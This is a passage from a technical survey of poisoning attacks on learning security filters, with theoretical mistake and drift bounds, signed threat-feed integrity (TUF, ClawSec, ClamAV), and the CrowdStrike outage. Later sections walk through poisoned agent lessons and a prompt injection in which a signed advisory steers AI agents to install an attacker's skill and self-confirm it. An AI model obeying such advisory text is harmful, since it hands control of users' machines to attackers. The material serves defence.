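Chen and colleagues tested three kinds of attack on three sets of agent tasks. ExpGuard had the lowest attack success and the highest task completion of any defence in all nine combinations of attack and task set. In one combination, attack success fell from 53.8% to 10.9%, while task completion rose from 33.1% to 69.5%. ExpGuard's weakest result was against poison that takes effect only when the agent reuses it later, and 26.5% of those attacks still succeeded in one set of tasks.

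ExpGuard's comparison with and without a lesson resembles Reject On Negative Impact. That spam defence measures a message's effect on old mail, whereas ExpGuard tests a lesson against the current task, so it can respond to harm that no stored example would reveal. The check added about 10 seconds to each task on average. It covers only lessons the agent explicitly looks up, and the main experiments did not include an attacker who writes lessons to deceive the risk model.

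### Which bounds stop which attacks

The table matches these attacks with the five bounds on learning: what may change, which evidence counts, how large a change may be, who or what approves it, and how to undo it.

| Attack | Most useful bound | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Spam full of ordinary words | Size of change: reject examples that cause broad harm | Nothing in a small test |
| Spam aimed at one future message | None reliably | Most of the attack |
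| Decoys with false labels | Evidence: learn only from samples that really break in | Decoys that fool the monitoring |
| Real worms with irrelevant features | None | A long delay before the filter works |
| Allergy attack on current traffic | Approval: backtest on normal traffic | Harm to traffic missing from the store |
| Allergy attack on future traffic | None reliably | Most of the attack |
| Broad policy learned from one real attack | Approval: test on newly written legitimate requests | 12% to 40% of legitimate requests still fail |
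| Planted memories | Evidence: give untrusted sources no authority | 2.6% to 6.2% of attacks |

Limits on what learning can change, such as Armorer Guard's fixed password alarms, work best against an attacker who wants to get something past the filter. They do less against allergy attacks, which teach the filter to block legitimate traffic, because a learning filter normally must be able to block new things. An operator can reduce the harm by letting new rules raise alerts without blocking traffic.

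Limits on the size of a change miss damage confined to a few messages. If a test contains 10,000 harmless messages and five of them are bids from one company, a filter that learns to block all five raises its false positive rate by only 0.05 percentage points, which SESG's 5-point limit would not detect. Reversion doesn't prevent such an attack either. It depends on someone noticing, and people rarely complain about a bid they never knew existed.

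Strict evidence rules can even help the worm in *Paragraph*. In the outbreak model, each extra sample the learner waits for allows about 1,000 more machines to be infected in the early stages. Human confirmation, as in SESG, would probably catch a message containing 90,000 unrelated words, but it would not remove the irrelevant features from a genuine worm, because the reviewer would correctly label the worm an attack.

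The attacks that still work under all five bounds use correctly labelled examples. They either delay learning or harm something too rare or too new to appear in a test. Vigilante's method deals with these attacks for worms, because a computer can check which input takes over a program. There is no equivalent check for spam or harmful requests. A scam deceives a person, so monitoring a server can't show which words deceived them.

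## Mathematical limits on learning from an adversary

Each attack in the previous section beat a particular filter, so a better learning method might have resisted it. In *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) proved that an attacker can force any signature learner to make a minimum number of mistakes, even if every label is correct. Later researchers have worked out when an operator can also set an upper limit on the damage.

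### The mistake-bound game

The proofs treat learning as a game in rounds. In each round, the attacker presents a message, and the filter classifies it as malicious or harmless and then learns the right answer. The attacker tries to cause as many mistakes as possible before the filter works out the true signature.

That signature consists of *n* tokens, byte strings that must all be present in a working attack. The attacker surrounds each token with look-alikes, so the filter has *r* equally plausible candidates for each token and *r*ⁿ possible signatures. The value of *r* depends partly on the learner, and is larger if the learner checks only how rare each token is in normal traffic than if it also checks pairs of tokens.

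Venkataraman and colleagues showed that an attacker can force any deterministic learner to make at least *n* log₂ *r* mistakes when the signature has *n* tokens with *r* candidates each. The attacker sends a message containing half the candidates for one token and all the candidates for the others. The message is malicious only if the real token is in the included half, and the filter has seen nothing that shows whether it is. Whichever answer the filter gives, some possible signature makes it wrong. The mistake rules out only half the remaining candidates for one token, so the attacker can repeat this log₂ *r* times for each of the *n* tokens. Against a filter that guesses at random, the attacker can still force half as many mistakes on average.

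Four tokens with 16 candidates each give 65,536 possible signatures. The attacker can force the filter to make 16 mistakes, or 8 on average if it is randomised.

Some methods do much worse than this minimum. An algorithm called Winnow needs on the order of n(log r + log n) mistakes, or 24 in this example. *The Perceptron algorithm versus Winnow* (Kivinen, Warmuth and Auer, 1997) shows that an adversary can force the Perceptron algorithm to make mistakes in proportion to the number of relevant tokens times the total number of tokens, which here is 4 × 64, or 256. Both figures leave out constant factors.

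### Forbidding one kind of mistake

Operators often want to rule out one kind of error altogether. If a filter may raise at most *t* false alarms, the attacker can make it miss at least (n − t)(r − 1) attacks. If it may miss at most *t* attacks, the attacker can force at least r^(n/(t+1)) − 1 false alarms. With four tokens and 16 candidates each, the results are:

| Errors the filter may make | What the attacker can force |
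|---|---|
| Either kind | 16 mistakes in total |
| At most one false alarm | 45 missed attacks |
| No false alarms | 60 missed attacks |
| At most one missed attack | 255 false alarms |
| No missed attacks | 65,535 false alarms |

A filter that must never raise a false alarm can flag a message only when every signature it hasn't ruled out would flag it. The attacker can therefore send real attacks that each leave out one fake token. The filter can't tell whether the missing token is the real one, so it has to let the message through. It then learns only that this token was fake. With 15 fakes for each of the four real tokens, the filter misses 60 attacks.

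A filter that must never miss an attack has the opposite problem, because it has to flag every message that matches any remaining signature. The attacker sends harmless messages that each contain one candidate for each of the four tokens. Each false alarm rules out only one of the 65,535 wrong combinations.

The second number is so much larger because a real attack carries more information than a harmless message. An attack that works without a token proves that the token is unnecessary, whatever the other tokens are, while a harmless message proves only that one particular combination is wrong.

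Because false alarms are such a problem when attacks are rare, designers tend to choose filters of the first kind, such as Polygraph's simplest signatures, which require every string the samples share. The *Paragraph* attack exploited this caution.

### When the assumptions fail

The number of forced mistakes is finite only because the true signature stays the same and the filter receives correct feedback after each mistake. Venkataraman and colleagues note that if the attacker can change the signature, the filter may never converge on the right one.

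A worm that exploits one flaw in one program comes close to meeting the first assumption, but a spammer or jailbreak author can switch to a new approach, which restarts the game. Feedback is also less reliable in practice, because missed attacks and wrongly blocked messages may go unreported. In the game, the filter can update after every message. If a real filter updates once a day, an attacker can repeat a successful message all day, so a mistake that would happen once in the game can happen thousands of times.

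The limits are weaker for attacks that share little with normal traffic. Suppose the filter has to be right only about attacks and about harmless messages that regularly occur, so the attacker gains nothing by inventing harmless messages to confuse it. Let *d* be the share of the signature's tokens that appear together in normal traffic. For learners that add up weights and compare the total with a threshold, the attacker can force at least log r / log(1/d) mistakes, or a quarter of that on average if the learner is randomised. In the example with four tokens, the minimum falls from 16 to 4 if two of them appear together in normal traffic, and to 10 if three do. A poor learner could still make many more mistakes than these minimums.

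### Filters that may decline to decide

A filter can also pass a doubtful item to a person. In a model that several researchers have studied since 2024, most messages come from ordinary traffic, but an attacker can insert others at any time. All labels are correct. The filter may abstain, which counts as an error on an ordinary message but not on an inserted one.

Edelman and Goel (2026) proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that if the filter doesn't know what ordinary traffic looks like, the attacker can force a total error on the order of √T over *T* messages, even when the possible rules are very simple. In their proof, the attacker divides the stream into about √T blocks, each with its own kind of message. Only one block, chosen at random, is ordinary traffic, and the filter cannot tell which. Each abstention has about a 1 in √T chance of falling on ordinary traffic,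 and each prediction has a similar chance of being wrong, so the errors add up to about √T over the whole stream.

In *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) worked out how a filter can trade mistakes for wrong abstentions. For the simplest classes of rule and an attacker who plans all the inserted messages in advance, the number of mistakes multiplied by the number of wrong abstentions is on the order of T, the total number of messages, and no method can do substantially better. Over a million messages, a filter could make about 1,000 of each, or 100 mistakes and 10,000 wrong abstentions.

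A filter can do much better if it knows the distribution of ordinary traffic. For the same million messages, Blanchard and colleagues give a method that makes at most 48 mistakes and, on average, at most two wrong abstentions, even if the attacker adapts. This is a strong argument for keeping a store of clean traffic that attackers cannot add to. But the proof assumes the filter knows this distribution exactly, and a store provides only a sample, which goes out of date.

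### Dragging a moving average

The mistake bounds limit the number of errors. When a detector learns what is normal, defenders also need to know how far an attacker can shift what the detector treats as normal. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) answers this for a simple detector that represents each message as a point and keeps the average of the last *n* points. The detector flags any message farther than a fixed radius from the average and learns from the messages it accepts.

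The best attack is to keep sending messages that lie just inside the boundary, in the direction of the intended attack. Each one moves the average by 1/n of the radius. The boundary moves too, so the next message can go slightly farther. After *i* messages, an attacker who controls all the traffic has moved the average by

D = i/n

where *D* is measured in radii. If the detector instead keeps every message it has ever accepted, each new one counts for less, and the displacement is at most

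D = ln(1 + i/n)

Neither version limits how far the average can move. For a detector that starts with 1,000 messages, moving the average by five radii takes 5,000 messages in the first case and about 147,000 in the second. But a detector that never discards old messages adapts more and more slowly to real changes, which defeats the purpose of learning.

A ceiling appears when the attacker controls only a share ν of the messages, because ordinary messages pull the average back. At each step the attacker's expected push is ν/n, and the expected pull is (1 − ν)D/n. The two balance at

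D = ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can therefore move the average by at most about 0.053 radii in expectation, however long the attack lasts. The limit rises to one radius if the attacker controls half the traffic.

This calculation assumes that the detector goes on accepting all ordinary messages. In reality, as the accepted region moves, some of them fall outside it and stop pulling the average back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a cap α on the false positive rate. If the rate exceeds the cap, the operator restores a safe version and pauses learning. The ceiling then becomes

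D ≤ [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

With a 5% share and a 0.5% false positive cap, this is about 0.058 radii, only slightly above the earlier figure. But the cap also lets attackers stop the detector from learning by deliberately triggering it.

### The test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested these formulas on 2,950 ordinary web requests recorded at a German research institute and on 20 kinds of attack. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained.

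Attacks were easy to hide when the attacker controlled all the traffic. The researchers used a detector that stored 250 requests and replaced the stored request most similar to each new one. The attacker never had to send more than about 88 requests, or 35% of the number stored, before the detector accepted the attack.

An attacker with limited control needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. The percentages are this low because all 20 attacks started less than 0.18 radii outside the boundary. For one attack on a Microsoft web server, the formula gave a critical share of 15.2%. In simulation, that attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

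Kloft and Laskov point out that sending 15% of the requests to a busy website would take a lot of resources. On a small site with a few hundred visits a day, it would take almost no effort. The analysis also assumes that the average of ordinary traffic stays constant, which may not hold for a detector built to follow changes.

### Certified limits

A certificate is a proof that no attack of a stated kind can do more than a stated amount of damage. Most certificates for poisoning assume the attacker corrupts a data set once, before training. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates certificates for an attacker who watches the learner and adapts after every update.

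The running average again shows how such a limit arises. Suppose the attacker controls 5% of the examples, and the filter discards any example more than one radius from a fixed reference point at the true average. Then the learned average is off by at most 0.05 radii in expectation. A lower learning rate slows the attacker but does not change that figure. Even an attacker who controls all the examples can move the average by only one radius. In Kloft and Laskov's detector, by contrast, the boundary moves with the average, so such an attacker can move the average any distance.

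Bose and colleagues also covered linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, and tested them on images and on ratings of chatbot answers. For the image tests, they calculated certificates for attackers who controlled 1% to 5% of the data, and none of the attacks they tried did more damage than the certified limit. They left neural networks, and therefore guard models, to future work.

Other researchers have certified more complex models against poisoned training data. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) covers attackers who can change a small number of examples by any amount. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) describes a sound and complete method, which certifies a model if and only if the model is safe from the specified attacks.

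Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied models that learn from one batch of data after another. They found cases that defeat a large family of defences, those that penalise each new version of the model for moving away from the previous one, which amounts to a soft limit on step size. If an attacker poisons a constant fraction of the batches and pushes in a consistent direction, the pushes look the same as a real change in the data, and the model is not guaranteed to approach the right answer even if each push is small.

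Guarantees are possible again if the attacker poisons only a fixed number of batches, even severely, because the defender can compare consecutive updates and reject suspicious ones. They are also possible if the attacker poisons many batches with limited noise that has no consistent direction, because the noise tends to cancel out.

This is consistent with Kloft and Laskov's result that an attacker with 5% of the traffic can stop their detector from ever settling on the true average, but can't push it more than about 0.053 radii away. Hu and Duan rule out a guarantee that the error will shrink to zero, but not a guarantee that it will stay small.

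### What this means for bounded updates

| Limit on learning | Effect on a patient attacker |
|---|---|
| Small steps, measured from the previous version | Slows the attack but sets no ceiling |
| Keeping all past evidence | Slows the attack greatly, and slows useful learning too |
| A cap on the attacker's share of the evidence | Sets a ceiling while ordinary traffic stays stable |
| A false positive cap that pauses learning | Stops large shifts, but a small one may be enough |
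| A maximum total distance from a fixed version | Sets a ceiling, but also limits how far the filter can adapt |

SESG's release rule belongs in the first row because its 5-point limit applies to each release separately. Also comparing each release with a fixed earlier version would turn the rule into a ceiling. The operator would then have to decide periodically whether to replace that fixed version, using evidence the attacker cannot influence.

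Sometimes a physical constraint provides a reference for checking new data. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that schedule machine maintenance. An attacker may tamper with sensor readings to make a failing machine look healthy. But a machine's remaining life never rises, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. The monitor uses this constraint to compare each new estimate with those it has already accepted, and passes implausible ones to a person. In tests, this stopped covert attackers from hiding failing machines, while a fixed range of allowed values did not. However, accepted estimates become part of the history, so an attacker may still be able to shift the comparison gradually with errors too small to trigger an alarm.

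Capping the share of evidence that one attacker can supply is the most promising of these limits for a filter that must keep adapting, but it works only if the operator can tell when many accounts belong to the same attacker. The share also has to be measured separately for each lesson. Spam that names a rival bidder may make up only 1% of a company's mail but nearly all the mail that mentions that bidder. LiSA's confidence rule has the same weakness, because honest users can outvote an attacker on a common subject but not on one that only the attacker reports.

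## Checking that a threat feed is authentic and current

A filter that subscribes to a threat feed uses information from outside its own traffic, so an attacker who can tamper with the feed doesn't need to poison the filter's training data. A forged entry could make the filter allow malware or block legitimate software. The attacker can also hide a new entry, which leaves the filter without a rule for the current attack.

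### What a signature proves

A publisher signs a feed with a private key, and subscribers check the signature with the matching public key. If anyone changes a single byte, the check fails. A valid signature therefore proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes.

A valid signature doesn't prove that a threat feed is current. A feed signed in March still has a valid signature in December, so an attacker who controls a download server can present the March copy as the latest. A signature also doesn't prove that the subscriber has received all the files that belong together, that the rules were meant for this kind of filter, or that the entries are true.

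An intruder can also produce valid signatures. In August 2008, someone broke into a signing system at Red Hat, a Linux company, and used it to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) reports that Red Hat believed the key never left its special hardware. But the computers of Red Hat's customers had no secure way to learn that they should stop trusting those signatures. Around the same time, an intruder reached the server that signed packages for Fedora, a version of Linux. Fedora sent out its new key in a package signed with the old key, which the intruder might have had.

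Samuel and colleagues also reviewed the updaters then in common use. Many signed their updates, but none used signed files to show that an update was recent.

### Four roles with separate keys

The Update Framework, begun in 2009, is designed to close these gaps. It is mainly used in software updaters, but it can distribute any kind of file, including detection rules. It divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys and signed file.

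| Role | What its signed file contains | Suggested lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that each role may use | Up to several years |
| Targets | The name, size and hash of each feed file | About as long as until the next files are due |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Slightly longer than the usual gap between changes |
| Timestamp | The version number of the current snapshot file | One or two days, if download servers synchronise daily |

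Each role also has a threshold, the number of its keys that must sign. If the threshold is two, a thief with one key can't sign anything that clients will accept. Samuel and colleagues, who suggested the lifetimes, recommend a threshold of at least two for the root and targets roles and consider one key enough for the other two roles.

The timestamp key must stay on a connected machine because an automated process uses it constantly. The specification advises keeping the root, targets and snapshot keys offline, though Samuel and colleagues let some projects automate the snapshot role as well.

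The targets role can delegate part of its authority. A publisher could, for example, let an outside researcher sign rules for email but not for web traffic. In a trial with PyPI, which then hosted more than 8,000 Python libraries, Samuel and colleagues gave each library its own role, so that a developer could sign only that library. This made the snapshot file large, at about 1.5 megabytes before compression.

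### The client's checks in sequence

The client begins with a root file that came with its software. It then works through five steps:

1. It downloads newer root files one version at a time. Each new file needs enough signatures from the previous file's keys and enough from its own, and its version number must be exactly one higher. When there are no more, the client checks that the latest root file has not expired.
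2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signatures. Neither the file's version number nor the snapshot version it lists may be lower than before, and the file must not have expired.
3. It downloads the snapshot file, which must match the timestamp file and have valid signatures. No targets file may have disappeared from the list or gone back to a lower version. The snapshot file must not have expired.
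4. It downloads the targets file, which must match the snapshot file, have valid signatures and not have expired.
5. It downloads the feed file, stopping at the listed size, and compares its hash with the one listed under that name.

If a check fails, the client discards the new file and stops. Only a file that passes all five steps reaches the filter.

A machine that has been switched off for a year can catch up safely by downloading every root file in order. If the old root file has a threshold of two and the new one a threshold of three, the new file needs two signatures from the old keys and three from the new ones.

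These checks deal with four attacks that signatures alone would miss.

| Attack | What the attacker does | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Offers an older file with a valid signature | Comparing version numbers with those already accepted |
| Freeze | Keeps offering the same file after a newer one exists | Expiry dates, especially the timestamp file's |
| Mix-and-match | Combines files that were never current together | The snapshot file's list of versions |
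| Fast-forward | Uses stolen keys to sign files with enormous version numbers | New timestamp and snapshot keys, which make the client delete its stored version numbers |

The framework lets a publisher recover from a fast-forward attack but doesn't prevent one. If someone with stolen keys signs a feed as version 1,000,000, clients will reject the genuine version 413 as a rollback. To recover, the publisher issues a new root file with new timestamp and snapshot keys. When a client detects the new keys, it deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files, which contain the inflated version numbers.

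### Version 405 and a week without news

Suppose a client holds version 412 of a feed, and an attacker who controls the download server offers it version 405. All the signatures are valid, because the publisher did release version 405. But the timestamp file from that release has a lower version number than the client's stored copy, so the client reports a possible rollback at step 2, before downloading any rules. The attacker could instead send the current timestamp and snapshot files with the old targets file. The client would then stop at step 4, because the snapshot file lists version 412.

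A newly installed client has never seen version 412, so it has no newer version to compare with version 405. It relies on expiry dates instead, and would reject version 405 once that release's timestamp file had expired.

The rollback check also affects how a publisher undoes an update. If version 412 turns out to contain a bad rule, the publisher can't offer version 405 again. It has to release the rules from 405 as version 413.

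Now suppose an attacker withholds all updates from the client for a week. The publisher signs a new timestamp file every day, even when the rules have not changed, and each file expires after two days. The client accepts one on Monday morning, and the attacker keeps sending that file. On Tuesday the file is still valid, so the client detects nothing wrong. By Wednesday morning it has expired, which shows that the client may be missing updates but not whether the cause is an attack or a broken server.

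Under the specification, the client compares version numbers before it checks expiry. If a timestamp file has the same version number as the stored one, the client should stop without an error. A client that followed these steps literally could therefore receive Monday's file all week without raising an alarm. To avoid this, it should also check whether its stored file has expired.

Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* describes expiring timestamps as the most controversial part of The Update Framework (TUF). When a timestamp expires, the software can stop working or show a warning, which users tend to ignore. If a publisher forgets to renew the timestamp file, every subscriber gets an alert. Sigstore advises renewing it two or three times as often as necessary, and doesn't recommend the method for most open-source projects, which have nobody on call to fix a failure.

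A security filter should probably keep using version 412 and alert its operator. If it shut down instead, an attacker could disable it just by blocking the feed. The filter also needs a correct clock, since an attacker who can set the clock back can hide the expiry.

### What each stolen key allows

Samuel and colleagues worked out what an attacker could do with each role's keys if the attacker could also answer a client's requests. The table assumes the attacker has stolen enough keys to reach the role's threshold.

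| Stolen keys | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Hide new rules until the snapshot, targets or root file expires |
| Snapshot, targets, or both | Nothing immediately |
| Timestamp and snapshot | Hide new rules until the targets or root file expires, and mix old files with new ones |
| Timestamp and targets | Hide new rules, as with the timestamp key alone |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Send malicious rules |
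| Root | Replace all the other keys and send malicious rules |

After most key thefts, the publisher can sign a new root file that leaves out the stolen keys. If the thief has enough root keys to meet the signing threshold, the publisher has to send clients a new root file by some other trusted route. In that case, the specification for The Update Framework advises assuming that the attacker has already taken over the affected machines.

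Separating the roles helps only if the keys are kept apart. If a server holds both the timestamp and snapshot keys, the targets key is the only obstacle to forged rules. The operator of a feed that reacts to attacks within minutes will be tempted to put that key on the server too, and then anyone who breaks in gets all three keys. The framework forbids clients from depending on an automated key for files they may install. But having a person sign every release slows the feed down, and some subscribers want new rules quickly, such as those that automatically scan with the newest Agent Threat Rules.

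As a compromise, a publisher could keep the main targets key offline and delegate signing to an automated key only for a separate folder of urgent rules. Subscribers could then let rules in that folder raise alerts but not block anything.

### ClawSec's signed feed

ClawSec is a free set of security add-ons for OpenClaw and related AI agents. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, and people extend it with packages called skills. *ClawSec*, the launch post from the project's parent company, SentinelOne, reports that researchers had found more than 200 malicious skills published within a few days. ClawSec's feed lists malicious skills and known flaws, and the software compares it with the skills an agent has installed.

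The software comes with the feed's public key, a practice known as pinning, so an attacker who takes over the website can't substitute their own key. By default, the client refuses a feed that lacks a valid signature. ClawSec's documentation, reproduced in Tessl's *clawsec-suite*, also describes a setting that accepts unsigned feeds, intended as a temporary measure for users who adopted the software before signed feeds were available. Nothing in the described setup turns this setting off automatically, so a user who forgets to turn it off will keep accepting unsigned feeds.

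ClawSec also publishes a signed list of file checksums. The manual installation script stops if the checksum of the downloaded software is wrong. For the feed, the client verifies checksums only when the list is available, so an attacker can skip this check by withholding the list, though the feed's own signature must still be valid.

When a skill is flagged, the software shows the user the advisory, recommends removal and asks for approval before deleting it. If someone tries to install a flagged skill, the installer stops and requires a second confirmation. A forged or mistaken advisory can therefore cause a false alarm, but it should not lead to a removal unless the user agrees.

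Like The Update Framework, ClawSec uses a signature and a pinned key, but it lacks most of the framework's protection against old data. Its documentation doesn't mention an expiry date or a check that a new feed is more recent than the last one. The feed has a version number, but this doesn't change with each release. It stayed at 0.0.3 when ClawSec (2026) updated the feed from 9 March to 10 March, and again in a proposed update for 11 March that had new contents and a new signature.

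In the earlier example, ClawSec's documented checks would not stop the attacker from replacing the current feed with last week's, or from sending the same feed all week. Someone who has published a malicious skill could use this to hide the advisory about that skill. The feed travels over an encrypted connection, so the attacker would first have to take over the server or defeat the encryption.

An attacker may find it easier to block the connection. ClawSec can then fall back on the copy of the feed that came with the software, which has a valid signature but may be months old. Each feed already includes the time of its last update, and the client keeps a record of what it has seen, so a small change would let the client reject a feed older than the last one it saw and warn the user when the latest one is too old.

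ClawSec also uses one key where the framework would use several. According to the project's description, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms (2026), automated tests ensure that the feed and software releases use the same public key. Anyone who stole the matching private key could forge both the advisories and the software that reads them, though the project has written procedures for replacing the key and responding to a theft.

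The documentation includes a short script for checking the feed by hand. The script confirms that the download has the right format and prints the new advisories, but it does not verify any signature, so a user who relies on it is protected only by the encrypted connection.

### ClamAV's databases

ClamAV, a free malware scanner developed by a team at Cisco, has distributed signed databases for many years. An old manual page, ClamAV's *CVD format*, lists the fields in each database header, including a version number, the build time, a checksum and a digital signature. The version number and build time let a scanner recognise an old copy. The header has no expiry date, so the scanner has to determine from the build time whether a database is too old.

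The older signatures cover an MD5 checksum, and researchers can construct two different files with the same MD5 checksum. To exploit this, an attacker would have to get ClamAV's publishers to sign a harmless file, then replace it with a malicious one that has the same checksum. That is much harder than altering a download, but US government security standards no longer allow MD5 for signatures.

ClamAV 1.5.0, released in October 2025, introduced a replacement signing method (ClamAV, 2025). Separate signature files now accompany the databases and the small patches that update them. The method uses a chain of certificates, in which one key certifies the next, so the publishers can replace the signing key without changing the key at the top of the chain.

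However, ClamAV falls back on the MD5 method if the new signature file is missing, as Linuxiac's *ClamAV 1.5 Antivirus Brings FIPS-Mode Signature Verification Support* explains. This fallback makes the change easier for everyone who distributes the databases, but it also lets an attacker force the weaker check by withholding the file. ClawSec's optional checksums have the same flaw. The Update Framework avoids it by stopping the update whenever a required file is missing.

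### STIX and TAXII

Many organisations exchange threat data using two standards from the industry body OASIS. One of them, STIX, is a format for describing threats. An indicator in STIX 2.1 contains a pattern to look for and the date from which it applies, and may also include an end date and a confidence score from 0 to 100. Authors can update an entry or mark it as revoked.

These fields help subscribers retire old entries, but STIX has no standard signature to protect them. An entry can name its author, but anyone who can alter the entry can also alter the name.

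TAXII specifies how to request such data from a server over HTTPS, which confirms which server the client has reached and prevents tampering on the way. If that server passes on reports from other organisations, HTTPS does not show who wrote them or whether the server changed them. A client can ask for everything added since a certain date, but a hacked server can reply that there is nothing new. Organisations that need stronger guarantees can sign STIX files and distribute them through a system such as The Update Framework.

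### Advisory text that an agent may obey

A conventional scanner only compares feed entries with files. An AI agent may read the whole entry, and a language model cannot reliably separate information from instructions, so anyone who can get text into an entry may be able to direct the agent.

Each ClawSec advisory has a title, a description and a recommended action, all in ordinary language. Some of this text comes from a US government database of software flaws, which an automated job searches every day. Other advisories begin as reports from the public. A maintainer reviews and labels each report, and the project's software then publishes it.

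Suppose an attacker reports a skill that is in fact malicious, but adds that the safest remedy is to install a "cleanup" skill, which the attacker wrote. The maintainer confirms that the reported skill is dangerous but overlooks the recommended remedy. The project signs the advisory, and thousands of agents receive a validly signed recommendation to install the attacker's software.

The security company Snyk has warned about this risk in two ClawSec add-ons. Snyk's automated April audit, *clawsec-feed* (2026), found that outside text could directly influence what an agent does. Snyk's *hermes-attestation-guardian* (2026), from May, notes that the second add-on prints instructions based on the feed and uses feed entries to decide whether an installation may continue. Snyk rated both risks medium and did not report an attack.

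OpenClaw itself had a related flaw. It accepts messages from other programs that wake the agent up. It checked that the sender was authorised, but could then place the message among the system instructions, the model's most trusted input. GitLab's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026) explains that the message should have counted as an untrusted event. Permission to send a message is not permission to give the agent orders, and neither is a valid signature on an advisory.

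Keeping an advisory's free text away from any decision is safer than searching it for hostile instructions, because a report about a prompt injection often has to quote the injection. Ordinary code can read the fixed fields, such as the name and version of the affected skill, and choose from a short list of responses like "warn" or "block installation". The description can go to a person. If a language model has to summarise it, that model, like the reader in CaMeL, should have no access to tools.

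ClawSec's installer partly works this way, since ordinary code compares the skill's name with the feed and stops if it finds a match. But the second confirmation is an extra option on the command that runs the installer. The installer cannot check whether a person or the agent added that option, so an agent that has followed instructions in a hostile advisory could confirm the installation itself. The confirmation would be more secure if it came through a separate program that the agent cannot control.

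## Testing and releasing updates that are genuine but may be wrong

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that crashed millions of Windows computers. The update was genuine and current, so the signature and version checks described in the previous section would not have stopped it. Operators also need to find out what an update does before it reaches every machine.

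### The CrowdStrike failure

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor monitors a computer for signs of intrusion, and the company updates it in two ways. It releases new versions of the software to its own staff first, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, it sends out Rapid Response Content, which specifies what the sensor should look for. Each Rapid Response Content update fills in the fields of a template already in the sensor. It contains text patterns and settings but no program code, so it is a bounded update in form.

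In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a template for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, a channel through which Windows programs exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the template's definition listed 21 fields, while the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. If an update required the sensor to examine a 21st value, the sensor would read past the end of the list.

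CrowdStrike's tests missed the mismatch because they all used a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. In March and April, the company released four updates based on the template, and these worked for the same reason.

On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more, one of which had a real pattern in the 21st field. A program called the Content Validator checked both against the template's definition, which specified 21 values, and passed them. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company trusted the validator, the March stress test and the earlier successful releases. It sent out the new content without a staged release.

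CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC. The next time Windows notified a sensor of named-pipe activity, the sensor tried to read the missing value. This part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes after releasing it, which protected machines that had not yet received it. But many of the others were restarting endlessly or stuck in recovery mode, and withdrawing the file did not repair them.

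A faulty CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*. The crash disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services, and cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion, according to Channel Dive. By 29 July, about 99% of sensors were back online.

The template limited what an update could contain, but the damage an update could do depended on the program that read it. That program, the sensor, had a fault and enough privilege to stop the machine. If the sensor had checked the length of the list, it could have rejected the bad pattern and kept running. If it had run outside the kernel, the same error would probably have crashed only the sensor.

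### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike added the missing length check within a week and corrected the number of values. Its tests now try a real pattern in every field of every template, and it tests each new update instead of relying on the first test for that template. It also releases these updates in stages, with a wait at each stage. Customers can now choose when and where to install Rapid Response Content, which they previously could do only for new versions of the sensor.

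Microsoft began a wider programme, the Windows Resiliency Initiative, later in 2024. It said it would require security vendors to release updates gradually. In June 2025 it announced a private preview, due in July, of a way to run security products outside the kernel (*The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025).

Channel Dive describes that part of the work as early and possibly years from completion. Moving out of the kernel also has drawbacks. A kernel driver can stop a malicious program before it does anything, while ordinary software may detect it only after it has started. Malware with the same privileges as the security product could also disable it. Tony Anscombe of ESET, one of the vendors working with Microsoft, expects some products to stay in the kernel.

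### How accurate threat feeds are

CrowdStrike's update failed because of a software fault. A threat feed can do harm even when the software works perfectly, because some of its entries are wrong. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight feeds of file fingerprints between December 2017 and July 2018.

Most entries appeared in only one feed. This was true of 73% of the addresses listed for scanning networks, 88% of those listed for guessing passwords, and over 97% in the other four categories. An operator who accepted only entries that appeared in at least two feeds would therefore discard most of the data.

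To estimate how much the feeds missed, the researchers used a network telescope, a block of about 16 million mostly unused addresses that records whoever probes it. In three months it recorded more than 20 million scanning addresses. All the scanning feeds together listed fewer than 2% of them. The feeds typically listed an address one to three days after the telescope first recorded it, or nearly nine days after in the slowest feed.

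Nobody has a complete list of which addresses are harmful, so Li and colleagues counted only entries that were clearly wrong or would cause serious disruption if blocked. Of the 47 feeds, 21 contained addresses of popular websites, including GitHub, Dropbox and Bing. One commercial malware feed added 3,489 addresses of content delivery networks, which host many unrelated websites on shared machines. These made up only 1.6% of the feed's new entries, but blocking one can cut off many harmless sites. The share of wrong entries is therefore a poor guide to the number of false alarms, which depends on how much ordinary traffic each wrong entry matches.

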